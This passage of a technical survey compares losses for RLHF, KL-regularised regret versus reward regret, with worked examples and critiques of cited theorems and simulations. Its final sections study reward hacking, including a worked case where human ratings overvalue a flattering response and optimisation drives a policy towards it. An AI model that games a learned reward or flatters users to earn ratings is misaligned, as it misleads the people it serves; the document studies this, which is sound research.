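where d counts features of pairs of responses, and the main theorem assumes that win probabilities are linear in these features. Chen and colleagues answer a question that Xie and co-authors had left open, since Xie and co-authors had conjectured that the exponential might be unavoidable. But a seventh power is also large. With constants ignored, R⁷ is smaller than e^R only when R exceeds about 21.5, and smaller than e^(2R) when R exceeds about 6.6.

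SE-POPO's guarantee bounds the reward gap, which Chen and colleagues define as the shortfall in expected reward, with no KL term, from the policy in their class with the highest expected reward. They use the KL penalty only during training, and it has to vanish as the data grow because the regret in win rate over a stage of T rounds includes a term β · T · KL(π_max ‖ π_ref). If the best policy always gives C in the three-response example, this term is about 6,900 for T = 10,000 and β = 0.1, which makes the bound useless. The theorem therefore requires β to shrink faster than 1/√T and the divergence to stay bounded. No method can improve on the slow rate in ε in the worst case for this loss.

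Chen and colleagues tested a simplified version on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with a reward model in place of human judges. After three rounds of data collection, the win rate on new prompts was 73.3% for SE-POPO, 73.0% for XPO and 72.4% for DPO with fresh data but no optimism. The differences are too small to be much evidence for or against the theory, and both optimistic methods also produced slightly longer responses.

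A separate test of the opponent is more informative. Using DPO without optimism, Chen and colleagues drew either both responses from the current policy or one from the current policy and one from the reference. Between the second and third rounds, the average reward rose from −3.35 to −0.02 when both came from the current policy, and from −4.09 to −2.63 when one came from the reference. (The paper's table swaps the two final values, contradicting its text and main results.) Win rates against the reference policy were close, at 91.2% and 89.4%, because both policies already beat it most of the time.

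## Why a guarantee on one loss does not carry over to the other

A fast-rate theorem guarantees a regularised gap below ε with about 1/(βε) labels, but this does not guarantee a reward gap close to ε with about as many labels. The rate is fast only if β stays fixed as ε shrinks, whereas the penalty is small enough for penalised value to approximate reward only if β shrinks with ε. High reward does not guarantee high penalised value either, because a policy can earn the highest reward and still incur a very large penalty.

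### One identity and two inequalities

Substituting J(π) = V(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) into the definitions of the two gaps gives

reward gap(π) = regularised gap(π) + G − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where G = V(π_max) − J(π*_β).

G is the same for every policy. It cannot be negative, because the penalised value of π*_β is at most its reward, which is at most the reward of π_max. It is also at most β · KL(π_max ‖ π_ref), because π*_β has at least as high a penalised value as π_max. Two inequalities follow:

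reward gap(π) ≤ regularised gap(π) + β · KL(π_max ‖ π_ref),

regularised gap(π) ≤ reward gap(π) + β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

In the three-response example at β = 0.2, G is 0.837 and the reward maximiser's penalty is 1.382.

| Policy | Penalty | Reward gap | Bound from the first inequality | Regularised gap | Bound from the second inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.950 | 1.494 | 0.112 | 0.950 |
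| Always B | 0.463 | 0.500 | 1.507 | 0.125 | 0.963 |
| Regularised optimum | 0.171 | 0.667 | 1.382 | 0 | 0.837 |
| Reward maximiser | 1.382 | 0 | 1.926 | 0.544 | 1.382 |

Both inequalities hold in every row. But rewards here lie between 0 and 1, so a reward gap cannot exceed 1, and the first inequality gives no information about these policies. At β = 0.1, the first inequality limits the regularised optimum's reward gap to 0.691, and the actual gap is 0.219.

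Two papers on multi-step problems contain versions of the first inequality. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prove it for π*_β itself, whose regularised gap is zero. They call the result well known, and note that the proof uses no special property of the penalty. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* proves it for any learned policy, with an expert in place of π_max. If the expert's own reward gap is ε_E, the learned policy's reward gap is at most

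ε_E + regularised gap + β · KL(expert ‖ π_ref).

An imperfect expert can give a better bound than a perfect one. In the example, an expert that always gives B adds 0.5 + 0.463 = 0.963 to the bound, while one that always gives C adds 1.382. The expert π*_β adds the least, an amount equal to G.

### Reward regret at a fixed β

More data can shrink the regularised gap in the first inequality but not the other term, which depends only on β, the reference policy and the true rewards.

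A small regularised gap in fact pins the reward gap to a particular value. Since the regularised gap equals β times the divergence from π*_β, Pinsker's inequality (which bounds the difference between two distributions by their KL divergence) gives

| V(π) − V(π*_β) | ≤ √( regularised gap(π) / (2β) )

for rewards between 0 and 1. In the example at β = 0.2, a policy with a regularised gap of 0.001 has a reward within 0.05 of the regularised optimum's. Its reward gap is therefore between 0.617 and 0.717.

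If the learner's regularised regret over T rounds totals R, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its total reward regret differs from 0.667 · T by at most √(T · R/(2β)). When R grows like log T, this bound grows only slightly faster than √T, so reward regret grows in proportion to T. For example, if R grows logarithmically from 50 after 10,000 rounds to 75 after a million, reward regret is between 5,550 and 7,790 after 10,000 rounds and between 653,000 and 680,000 after a million. Lower regularised regret would only bring reward regret closer to 0.667 · T.

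Ji and colleagues warned in March 2026 that a method with logarithmic regularised regret "might not achieve optimal ordinary cumulative regret". The failure in the example is more severe. The method's ordinary regret grows as fast as that of a learner that never improves, although it loses less per round.

In a simulation in their appendix, they ran KL-UCB for a million rounds with five responses, a uniform reference policy and rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, the learned policy stayed near the reference and converged towards π*_β. With β = 0.1 it moved closer to the policy that always gives the best response, and with β = 0.02 it moved closer still. The best of five random rewards exceeds the second best by 1/6 on average. With that difference, the regularised optimum gives the best response 1.4 times as often as the second best at β = 0.5, and about 4,000 times as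 often at β = 0.02. A weak penalty therefore did little harm in these problems, but only because the best response usually had a clear lead.

### Shrinking β with the target

The obvious repair is to make β small enough that the extra term is harmless. Suppose the developer knows a number L that is at least KL(π_max ‖ π_ref), and wants a reward gap of ε. Setting

β = ε/(2L)

makes the extra term at most ε/2, so it is enough to bring the regularised gap below ε/2. With constants, log N and coverage left out, the fast-rate formula then gives

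1/(β · ε/2) = 4L/ε²

labels. The fast rate has become a slow rate, because β now contains a factor of ε.

In the three-response example, L = log 1000, or about 6.9. For ε = 0.01, β has to be 0.00072, and the formula gives 276,000 labels for a regularised gap of 0.005. At a fixed β of 0.2, it gives 1,000 labels for the same regularised gap, but the reward gap can then be about 0.7.

| Target reward gap ε | Required β | Fast-rate formula, 4L/ε² | Slow-rate formula, 4/ε² | Fast-rate formula at fixed β = 0.2 |
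|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0072 | 2,760 | 400 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.00072 | 276,000 | 40,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.000072 | 27.6 million | 4 million | 10,000 |

Once β shrinks, the fast-rate formula is no longer the better of the two. The target for the regularised gap, ε/2, equals L times β, so whenever L exceeds 1 the penalty no longer reduces the number of labels. Dividing ε by ten multiplies the fixed-β column by ten and the two columns before it by a hundred.

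The quadratic bound of Zhao and colleagues divides the squared reward error by β. If β is proportional to ε, reducing the gap to ε requires a squared error of order ε². That takes about 1/ε² labels, as it would without a KL penalty.

Shrinking β also makes coverage worse. In the example, π*_β at β = 0.00072 needs almost the same coverage as the reward maximiser, and the exp(1/β) factor in the bounds for greedy sampling becomes exp(1380), a number with about 600 digits.

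The same thing happens online. For K unrelated responses, and with logarithms left out, KL-UCB's regularised regret is at most of order K/β. Adding the extra term for each of T rounds bounds reward regret by about

K/β + β · T · L.

The best choice is β = √(K/(TL)), which gives 2√(KTL). With K = 3, L = 6.9 and T = one million, that is about 9,100, far below the 667,000 that π*_β loses at β = 0.2. But it grows like √T, the classical rate for ordinary bandits.

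Liu gives the multi-step version. With a uniform reference policy, H effective steps and A possible actions at each step, the regularised optimum is within β · H · log A of the highest achievable reward. Approximating the highest reward to within ε therefore means setting β to about ε/(H · log A), or about 0.011 when H = 40, A = 10 and ε = 1. Since ε is then larger than β, Liu's sample complexity of K · H³/(ε · max(ε, β)), where K is the number of state-action pairs, becomes K · H³/ε², the known optimal sample complexity without regularisation.

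Liu points out that this agrees with an earlier result. *KL-Entropy-Regularized RL with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (Kozuno, Yang and colleagues, 2022) analyses an algorithm that uses KL and entropy penalties in its updates. It shows that the algorithm needs nearly the smallest possible number of samples to find an ε-optimal policy when ε is small enough. That number still grows like 1/ε² because the policy is judged by reward alone. A method that uses a penalty can therefore be optimal for reward, but the penalty doesn't give it a faster rate.

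### Changing the policy after training

A developer could also keep β fixed, train with the penalty, and then always give the response with the largest ratio π̂/π_ref, which is the one the learner estimates to be best. With accurate reward estimates, this would reduce the 0.667 to zero.

But a small regularised gap does not ensure estimates that accurate. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often and their true rewards are nearly equal. An error d in the estimated difference between their rewards produces a regularised gap of about d²/(8β). A regularised gap of 0.001 at β = 0.2 therefore allows an error of 0.04, enough for the sharpened policy to choose a response that is worse by almost that much. To bring d down to ε, the learner has to bring the regularised gap down to ε²/(8β). By the fast-rate formula, that takes

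1/( β · ε²/(8β) ) = 8/ε²

labels. The penalty weight cancels, and the slow rate returns.

No better conversion can avoid this in general. The classical lower bounds on reward apply to every procedure that turns labelled data into a policy, whatever objective it uses in training and whatever it does to the policy afterwards. Online, every algorithm has reward regret of at least order √(KT) on some K-response problem. Reward regret therefore cannot always be at most a constant multiple of regularised regret, because KL-UCB's logarithmic bound on regularised regret would then contradict this lower bound.

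The earlier single-prompt example, in which the learner cannot tell which of two responses is better by Δ, also shows that no constant multiple of the loss with the penalty can bound the loss on reward. Summed over the two possible cases, the learner's loss is Δ on reward but can be as little as about Δ²/(4β) with the penalty. At β = 0.2 and Δ = 0.01, these sums are 0.01 and 0.000125, a ratio of 80. Dividing Δ by ten raises the ratio to 800.

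### High reward with a large regularised gap

In the other direction, the second inequality adds the learned policy's penalty. This term also does not vanish as the data grow, so the reward maximiser's regularised regret rises by 0.544 per round in the three-response example at β = 0.2.

The problem can arise without any rare or unfamiliar responses. Suppose a prompt has a million equally good answers, such as different wordings of the same advice, and the reference policy gives each of them equally often. All rewards are equal, so the regularised optimum is the reference policy. A policy that always gives the same answer has a reward gap of zero. Its regularised gap is

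β · log(1,000,000) = 0.2 · 13.8 = 2.76,

nearly three times the whole reward range. The second inequality holds with equality here. The loss comes entirely from reduced diversity, which expected reward doesn't measure.

A good response C that the reference policy almost never gives has a similar effect. As C's probability under the reference policy approaches zero, the reward-maximising policy's regularised gap grows without limit, while its reward gap stays at zero.

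The regularised gap can even be infinite for a policy that almost always gives a good response. Suppose the reference policy gives a good response with probability 0.999, gives a poor one with probability 0.001, and never gives a third. The good response has reward 1 and the other two have reward 0. A learned policy that gives the good response 99.999% of the time and the third response otherwise has a reward gap of 0.00001, much smaller than the reference policy's 0.001. Its regularised gap is infinite because it sometimes gives a response that has probability zero under the reference policy.

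This is an example of the problem that Misra and colleagues point out. The learned policy differs from the regularised optimum by less than 0.00002 in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same set of responses.

The regularised gap is infinite here only because the reference gives the third response a probability of exactly zero. If that probability were 10⁻³⁰, the learned policy's regularised gap would be only 0.00012 at β = 0.2. A response that a policy gives with probability q, and the reference with a much smaller probability p, adds about β · q · log(q/p) to the penalty, so a response the policy rarely gives adds little as long as p is positive. Language models normally give every response some probability, so the case of a million equally good answers is the more realistic concern for them.

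### What transfers when policies are close

Misra and colleagues prove two lemmas that partly transfer a guarantee from one loss to the other. Both apply to a policy whose average total variation distance from the regularised optimum is at most t. The lemmas use costs, which are negated rewards, between 0 and c_max.

The first lemma concerns only reward. For any reference policy, the learned policy's expected cost exceeds the regularised optimum's by at most 2 · t · c_max.

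The second lemma concerns the regularised gap and does need one. It assumes that for every candidate policy, prompt and response,

| log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) | ≤ V_max/β.

Under this assumption, the regularised gap is at most 2 · t · (c_max + V_max). Policies of the form π_ref · exp(r̂/β)/Z, with estimates r̂ between 0 and 1, satisfy the condition with V_max = 1, so their regularised gap is at most 4t if the rewards are also between 0 and 1. The absolute value in the condition also excludes policies that assign zero probability to a response the reference can give, which is why the exact reward maximiser usually fails it.

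The first lemma and Pinsker's inequality together turn a bound on the regularised gap into a guarantee on reward, but only relative to the regularised optimum π*_β and at a slower rate. If the regularised gap is of order 1/n, the policy's distance from π*_β, and hence its shortfall in reward, is bounded only to order 1/√n.

The loss in reward can actually follow this slower rate. In the earlier two-response example at β = 0.5, if the learner underestimates the better response's reward by 0.1, its policy gives that response 60.2% of the time instead of 64.9%. The regularised gap is only 0.0024, but the policy's expected reward is 0.047 lower than that of π*_β, close to the maximum shortfall of 0.049 allowed by Pinsker's inequality. The regularised gap is small because the policy also incurs a smaller penalty, which offsets most of the lost reward. Chowdhury and colleagues compare with π*_β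 but count only reward, so a fast rate for the regularised gap does not carry over to their measure of loss.

Neither lemma mentions π_max, so a bound on the reward gap still has to include V(π_max) − V(π*_β).

The lemmas also help in the other direction if the best response leads every other by at least Δ. A policy with a reward gap of δ on such a prompt gives responses other than the best at most δ/Δ of the time. If the regularised optimum gives them a fraction w of the time, the total variation distance between the two policies is at most the larger of δ/Δ and w. For a policy computed from reward estimates between 0 and 1, the second lemma then limits the regularised gap to

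4 · max(δ/Δ, w).

In the three-response example at β = 0.05, w is 0.0045, so a policy of this form with a reward gap of 0.001 has a regularised gap of at most 0.018. At β = 0.2, w is 0.934 and the bound is useless. The guarantee carries over only when the regularised optimum is close to the reward maximiser.

### When transfer is harmless

The simplest harmless case is a reference policy that already favours the best responses. Let p be the total probability that the reference policy gives to the highest-reward responses. Müller and Cayci's version of the first inequality uses the reward-maximising policy closest to the reference, and for one prompt that policy's divergence from the reference is log(1/p). If p is 0.9, a penalty weight of 0.05 adds at most about 0.005 to the reward gap. For text, p can be much larger than the probability of any single response, because many wordings may be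 equally good.

A high p also reduces the number of labels needed when β shrinks. With p = 0.9, L is 0.105, and a target of ε = 0.01 allows β = 0.047. The formula 4L/ε² then gives about 4,200 labels, compared with 40,000 at the slow rate. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* reduces the number of labels this way and remarks that any reference policy close enough to a near-optimal one would work. But the number of labels still grows as 1/ε², and the reference policy here already has a reward gap of at most 0.1, so there is less left to gain.

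Transfer is also much cheaper when the best response has a clear lead. The first inequality lets the regularised optimum's loss of reward fall only in proportion to β. Müller and Cayci prove that for a fixed problem it falls like exp(−Δ/β), up to a polynomial factor, where Δ depends on the problem. They also prove a lower bound of the same form. In the three-response example, Δ is the lead of C over B, or 0.5:

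| β | Reward gap of the regularised optimum | Limit from the first inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.667 | 1.382 |
| 0.1 | 0.219 | 0.691 |
| 0.05 | 0.0022 | 0.345 |
| 0.025 | 0.0000001 | 0.173 |

The linear limit is still nearly the best possible when Δ is unknown. Suppose there are two responses, and the reference gives the better one with probability p below one half. If the better response leads in reward by β · log((1 − p)/p), the regularised optimum gives each response half the time and so loses half of that lead. For p = 0.001 the loss is 3.45β, which is half of the limit in the first inequality. Such a problem exists for every β, so no choice of β guarantees the exponential improvement on all problems.

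When a learner does know Δ, it can keep the 1/ε rate up to a logarithm. The variational formula for the KL divergence gives

reward gap(π) ≤ 2 · regularised gap(π) + (2β/p) · exp(−Δ/(2β)),

provided that the best response leads by at least Δ and has reference probability p. In the example, β = 0.02 makes the last term about 0.00015. A regularised gap of 0.005 then ensures a reward gap of just over 0.01. With coverage and logarithms left out, that takes 1/(0.02 · 0.005) = 10,000 labels, compared with 40,000 at the slow rate. However, a learner that uses the lead directly can do better still. It can identify the best response with a number of labels proportional to 1/Δ², up to logarithms, and then always give that response.

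Two policies with the same KL divergence from the reference also compare the same way under both losses, because by the identity their reward gaps differ by the same amount as their regularised gaps. If their divergences are unequal, these two amounts differ by β times the difference in divergence. At β = 0.1, for example, a policy whose divergence is larger by 5 needs 0.5 more reward to have the same penalised value.

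## Which loss to use: the arguments for each

Anyone who applies these bounds has to choose which loss to measure success by. Theorists have defended the regularised gap, the reward gap, and a third measure that scores only the response with the highest fitted reward.

### The penalised objective as the real target

*RL with KL Penalties Is Better Viewed as Bayesian Inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference policy as a prior belief about which response to give. The likelihood's role is played by exp(r/β), which measures how strongly the reward supports each response. Multiplying the two and normalising, as in Bayes' rule, gives the regularised optimum.

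In the three-response example at β = 0.2, the prior odds of C against A are 1 to 900. C's reward is higher by 1, so the likelihood ratio is e⁵, or about 148 to 1, in favour of C. The posterior odds are therefore 148 to 900, or about 1 to 6, which agrees with the optimum's probabilities of 0.066 for C and 0.399 for A.

On this reading, the regularised gap is the natural loss. Divided by β, it is the KL divergence of the learned policy from the posterior, which variational inference (a standard way to approximate a posterior) minimises. The reading also gives a reason to keep the reference policy in the score. A reward model captures the qualities that raters noticed, while the reference policy has learned from a large body of text what fluent responses look like and how much they vary.

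The weak point is β, because developers choose it, whereas Bayes' rule has no adjustable weight on the evidence. Lowering β from 0.2 to 0.1 raises C's posterior probability from 6.6% to 58.6%. A developer who picks the β whose model people like best is using a criterion that doesn't come from Bayes' rule.

A defender can answer that the Bradley–Terry model supplies a natural scale. In that model, exp(r₁ − r₂) is the odds that a person prefers the first response to the second. At β = 1, the regularised optimum therefore multiplies the reference odds by the preference odds. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by the tenth power of the preference odds, as if ten people had independently made the same judgement. This makes the Bayesian reading work, but anyone who uses the common setting of 0.1 has to justify counting each preference ten times.

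In the setting of Misra and colleagues, users edit a model's drafts, and the way they edit determines β, which the theory takes as known. The ratio between how often users turn y into y′ and how often they turn y′ into y is π*_β(y′)/π*_β(y), so the regularised optimum π*_β is the distribution that editing leaves unchanged. If users turn any draft into the best response with probability at least γ, each round of editing multiplies a policy's total variation distance from the optimum by at most 1 − γ.

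Even here, matthe regularised optimum does not minimise the users' editing work. One of their examples, with numbers filled in, has ten responses and a uniform reference policy. Whatever the draft, the user ends up with the best response 55% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, and any change has an editing cost of 1. This behaviour sets β at about 0.21, and the regularised optimum also gives the best response 55% of the time. Its expected editing cost is 0.675, compared with 0.45 for always giving the best response.

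### Reward as the outcome that users care about

Users have to make edits, but divergence from a reference model does not itself burden them. Misra and colleagues accept this, although their theorems bound the regularised gap. One of their methods uses a bandit algorithm to choose among several trained policies over 200 test rounds, based only on the observed amount of editing. Their results also show that a statistical criterion can be a poor guide to how much editing a policy needs. They tuned each method for the likelihood of held-out edits, yet on summarisation, with simulated users who applied all their preferences, the DPO policy needed more editing than the untrained model (1.08 against 0.95, normalised by length). Adding a supervised loss to DPO reduced the figure to 0.21. These results are only indirect evidence against using the regularised gap as the loss, because likelihood is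 a different criterion.

Developers' practice also suggests that the penalty is a training device. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal as true reward and treats the penalty as one way to reach it. The paper points out that the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo left the penalty out for tasks with rule-based rewards. If divergence from the reference were bad in itself, a more reliable reward would be no reason to stop penalising it.

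The best objection to leaving out the penalty is that a developer may want varied responses, which is why Xiong and colleagues count it. A reward function that scores one response at a time can't express this preference, because no mixture of responses has a higher expected reward than the best single response. A developer who wants a model to tell different stories to different people needs a loss that depends on the whole distribution of responses.

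The KL penalty is a poor way to get varied responses, because it preserves whatever variety the reference policy has and adds none. If all responses have equal reward, the regularised optimum is the reference policy, even if that policy gives the same response 99% of the time. Someone who values variety could measure it directly, for example by the entropy of the responses, and report it beside the reward gap.

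### Only the top-ranked response

Kang argues that many applications use a reward model only to pick a response, so the probabilities of the other responses do not matter. His loss is the temperature-zero regret. Temperature sets the amount of randomness in sampling, and at zero the system always gives its top choice. For a fitted reward r̂, let a(x) be the response to x that r̂ ranks highest among those the reference policy can give. The temperature-zero regret is the expected true reward of the best of these responses minus that of a(x). This is the reward gap of a deterministic policy, compared only with responses the reference can give. Bandit theorists call this kind of loss simple regret.

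Suppose that in the three-response example the learner has A and B right but misjudges C, whose true reward is 1:

| Estimated reward of C | Top-ranked response | Temperature-zero regret | Regularised gap at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | B | 0.5 | 0.010 |
| 0.6 | C | 0 | 0.008 |
| 1.4 | C | 0 | 0.067 |

The two losses rank the three estimates differently. An estimate of 1.4 leads to the best choice of response, but it gives the largest regularised gap of the three.

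Kang assumes realisability and two further conditions. First, the class of candidate rewards is compact, so a finite number of its members can approximate the whole class to any chosen accuracy. If the response space is continuous, the candidates must also vary continuously with the response. Second, there is a margin Δ > 0 such that, under every candidate, the best response to almost every prompt has a reward at least Δ higher than any other response.

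With n comparisons between responses from the reference policy, the expected temperature-zero regret is then at most

2 · Δ_max · N · e^(−cn),

where Δ_max is the largest possible loss from one choice, N is the number of candidates needed to approximate the class at a certain accuracy, and c is a constant. To bring the regret below ε, the learner needs only about log(1/ε) comparisons. Online, with greedy sampling, the expected regret summed over all rounds stays below a constant, however long learning continues. The learner still draws its responses at random, but the loss ignores those draws and scores only the response that the current fit would choose.

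### Why the regret is zero or above a fixed level

If two candidates differ by less than Δ/2 on every response, they rank the same response first, because changes that small cannot overturn a lead of Δ. Finitely many balls of radius Δ/8 cover the class because it is compact, so the candidates produce only finitely many rules for choosing a response. Any two different rules disagree on a positive fraction of prompts, and there is a smallest such fraction, q, because there are finitely many pairs of rules. A wrong choice lowers the reward by at least Δ, so the regret of any fit is either zero or at least qΔ. With Δ = 0.5 and q = 0.01, no fit can have a regret between 0 and 0.005.

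The learner therefore only has to rule out the fits with a regret of qΔ or more. Each of them predicts people's choices worse than the true reward does, and compactness again implies that the gap is at least some γ > 0 for all of them. The chance that one of them matches the random data as well as the true reward does falls exponentially with n. Online, the policy keeps changing, but greedy sampling gives every response at least a fixed fraction of its reference probability, so each round adds evidence against these fits. The chance of choosing one of them after t rounds falls exponentially with t, so the sum of these chances over all rounds is finite.

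An appendix extends the result to preferences that aren't based on a reward function, for a finite set of responses and a finite class of M preference models.

### Kang's simulation

Kang tested the prediction on a problem with six responses, a uniform reference policy and prompts described by five numbers. The reward is linear in a 5 × 5 matrix of unknown weights between 0 and 1. In the online test, he ran greedy sampling for 200 rounds, 50 times at each of β = 1, 1/2 and 1/3. The regret per round fell to almost zero well before round 100, so the cumulative regret levelled off.

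In the offline test, regret was averaged over 200 datasets, and two curves were fitted to the averages for n = 100 to 1,000 comparisons. On a logarithmic scale, exponential decay explained 87.5% of the variation (R²), compared with 65.6% for decay in proportion to 1/n.

This evidence for an exponential rate is weaker than it looks. The exponential curve has two free parameters, one more than the other curve. The results at the 91 sample sizes are not independent, because they use growing portions of the same datasets. At 100 comparisons, the fitted exponential curve has already fallen to about 0.0001. Since a wrong choice loses at least 0.27 in this problem, the model was then choosing wrongly on at most about 0.04% of prompts. The curves therefore describe the rare errors that remain after most of the learning.

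Kang also had to search for a suitable problem. His program rejected 46 random problems before finding one where the best response led by at least 0.2 on all 20,000 prompts. Even with six responses, such a margin on every prompt is unusual.

### How much depends on the margin

The theorem requires the margin to hold for every candidate reward, and Kang acknowledges that the class in his simulation violates this requirement. The class includes the zero matrix, under which all six responses tie.

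Removing that matrix would not solve the problem. Suppose one candidate ranks B first on some prompt, another ranks C first, and the weights can move continuously from one to the other. Along the way, two responses must tie for first place, which the condition forbids. A linear or neural reward class whose weights range freely over a box can therefore meet the condition only if, on almost every prompt, all its members rank the same response first. In that case the learner needs no data. A finite class can meet the condition and still leave something to learn, but the learner then soon identifies the true reward exactly, and the regularised gap also shrinks exponentially.

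The offline result still holds under the weaker assumption that only the true reward has a margin Δ. Any fit with positive regret must then be wrong by at least Δ/2 on some response, and the rest of the proof applies to all fits with an error that large. The constants now depend on the true reward, so the guarantee is no longer uniform over a class of problems. The same change works online, and it would explain why the simulation behaved as predicted.

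Temperature-zero regret is a reward gap, so without a margin the classical lower bounds apply and the worst-case rate is again 1/ε². Kang contrasts his rates with the slower known rates for regularised regret, and concludes that identifying the best response is much easier than recovering the whole policy. But the rates he compares differ in their assumptions as well as their loss, and when two responses are nearly equal, identifying the better one is harder than recovering the policy.

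In defence, Kang argues that people cannot reliably tell nearly equal responses apart, so small differences in reward may not matter. If so, it is more direct to accept any response within Δ of the best. A reward model that is accurate to within Δ/2 on every response always picks an acceptable one. By the same compactness argument, the chance of an unacceptable choice falls exponentially, without a margin assumption. This version suits text better because a good answer usually has many equally good wordings.

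### The constants and the range of responses

The constant in the online theorem grows exponentially in 1/β. For comparisons between pairs, with rewards between −1 and 1 after centring, the bound on total regret is at least about

1,570 · exp(8/β)

times the largest possible loss from one choice. At β = 1 that is more than four million, so the theorem does not explain why regret levelled off within 100 rounds. Part of the exponential comes from the method of proof. The appendix on general preferences uses a different argument, and the exponential in its bound is only exp(2/β).

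Coverage still matters. In the three-response example, the chance that n comparisons between reference responses never include C is about e^(−0.002n), which is 13.5% after 1,000 comparisons. If the learner has no other way to learn C's reward, the regret cannot reliably fall faster than this probability. If the reference policy gave C with probability 10⁻³⁰, the decay would still be exponential but far too slow to help in practice.

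Temperature-zero regret counts only responses that the reference policy can give, so it can be zero even when the system misses an excellent response that the reference never gives. But language models normally give every response some probability, so the top-ranked response comes from among all possible texts, which are too many to search. Best-of-N sampling searches only a few of them, and temperature-zero regret does not measure the resulting loss.

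Sampling from the trained policy at temperature zero does not solve this, because it selects the most probable response, which may not have the highest reward. In the example at β = 0.2, the regularised optimum gives B most often, although C has the highest reward. A system that always gave B would lose 0.5 in reward even if its reward estimates were perfect.

### When the reward itself is wrong

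All three positions rely on guarantees that assume realisability, under which the fitted reward approaches the true one with enough data. This is a weakness because developers often justify the KL penalty as protection against reward errors that more data would not correct.

The theory defines the true reward as the quality that people would assign to a response, so even an exact fit inherits their mistakes. Suppose people rate C at 1 because it flatters them, but it does them no good, while the ratings of A and B are accurate. With unlimited data, the learner finds the regularised optimum for the ratings:

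| Policy | Probability of C | Average rating | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| β = 0.3 | 0.019 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.066 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| β = 0.15 | 0.176 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.586 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| β = 0.05 | 0.996 | 1.00 | 0.002 |

As β falls, the average rating keeps rising, but the benefit peaks near β = 0.15 and then falls sharply. None of the three losses reflects this drop. The regularised gap is zero for every trained policy, the reward gap falls steadily from 0.80 to 0.002, and the temperature-zero regret is zero throughout because C has the highest rating. The best β depends on the benefit of C, and the ratings are misleading about that benefit.

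*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) describes the same pattern in an experiment from Gao et al. (2023). As training moved the policy away from the initial model, the score from the learned reward kept rising, while the score from a stronger reward model rose at first and then fell.

### Bounds that allow a persistent reward error

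Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, do not require the reward error to vanish. Reward shift is their term for training the reward model on responses from earlier policies but using it to score responses from the current one. For any fixed policy π, they bound the difference between its estimated and true penalised values by s · √C_π, where s is the reward model's root mean squared error on its own training distribution and C_π is the policy's average probability ratio relative to that distribution, which covers prompts as well as responses. Huang and colleagues use the same quantity, s · √C_π, to justify their chi-squared penalty. The KL penalty is the same in both the estimated and true values and cancels, so the bound also holds for reward alone.

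In the flattery example, the ratings are wrong only about C, which makes up a thousandth of the reference data, so s is only 0.032. The ratings overstate the policy's benefit by 0.066 at β = 0.2, where the bound is 0.086, and by 0.586 at β = 0.1, where the bound is 0.587. A reward model with a small error on the reference data can therefore be badly wrong about the policy it helps train.

Tang and colleagues also separate the effect of new prompts from that of a new policy. If coding questions make up 5% of the labelled prompts but half of the prompts in use, that change alone multiplies the bound by 2.3. Most regret bounds leave out this factor by assuming that prompts come from the same distribution throughout.

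The result concerns the error in one policy's estimated value and does not compare that policy with the best one, so it is not a regret bound. Developers also cannot compute s, because it depends on the true reward.

The same paper shows that the objective developers optimise may not be J either. In practice, they often estimate the penalty from the log ratio of each sampled response and clip extreme values. Clipping reduces noise, but it also changes the objective, and more data does not undo that. With ratings as the reward and β = 0.2, clipping the log ratio at 4 reduces the penalty for always giving C from 1.38 to 0.8. That policy then scores 0.2, above the regularised optimum's 0.165, even though it scores below the reference under the exact objective. Anyone who treats the penalised objective as the real target therefore needs to know which version the training used.

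### Other ways to hedge against a wrong reward

Ackermann and colleagues accept that a KL penalty can keep the policy where the reward model is accurate, but object that it also limits how much the policy can learn. They replace it with a penalty on the squared size of the policy's gradient. This steers training away from sharp peaks in the learned reward, which are probably errors if the true reward changes smoothly.

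In one run, a small model learned to solve mathematics problems from another language model's scores. The gradient grew just as the true reward collapsed, and the new penalty prevented the collapse. The paper reports that this penalty outperformed the KL penalty across several tasks, including RLHF. The proof assumes continuous actions and Gaussian policies, which do not describe text. The paper also does not claim that the method avoids rewards that are wrong over a broad region. For example, if raters overvalue flattery in every form, the error has no sharp peak for the method to avoid.

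Wang, Liu and Blanchet argue that staying near a reference policy suppresses useful improvement and leaves open what the objective should be. They suggest choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. An adversary may change the learned rewards for a prompt by a total of at most w, and regret is the policy's shortfall from the best policy under the changed rewards. Pessimistic methods guard against a low value rather than a large shortfall.

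With learned rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 for responses A, B and C, and w = 1, the best policy gives B 25% of the time and C 75% of the time. Its regret is at most 0.375, compared with 0.5 for always giving C. A small w leads back to the top-ranked response, and a very large w leads to a uniform policy. On one benchmark, the method's score from a separate reward model peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.20 for PPO and 0.79 for a method that guards against the worst-case value. The evaluator was again a model, so the result shows robustness to one reward model's errors but not to errors that both models share.

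This policy does not depend on how often the reference gives each response, which can raise or lower its average benefit. In the flattery example its average benefit is 0.125, compared with 0.31 for the KL-regularised policy at β = 0.15. The KL-regularised policy does better there because the reference rarely gives C, the overrated response. If C were as good as its rating, the robust policy would have an average benefit of 0.875 and the KL-regularised policy only 0.49.
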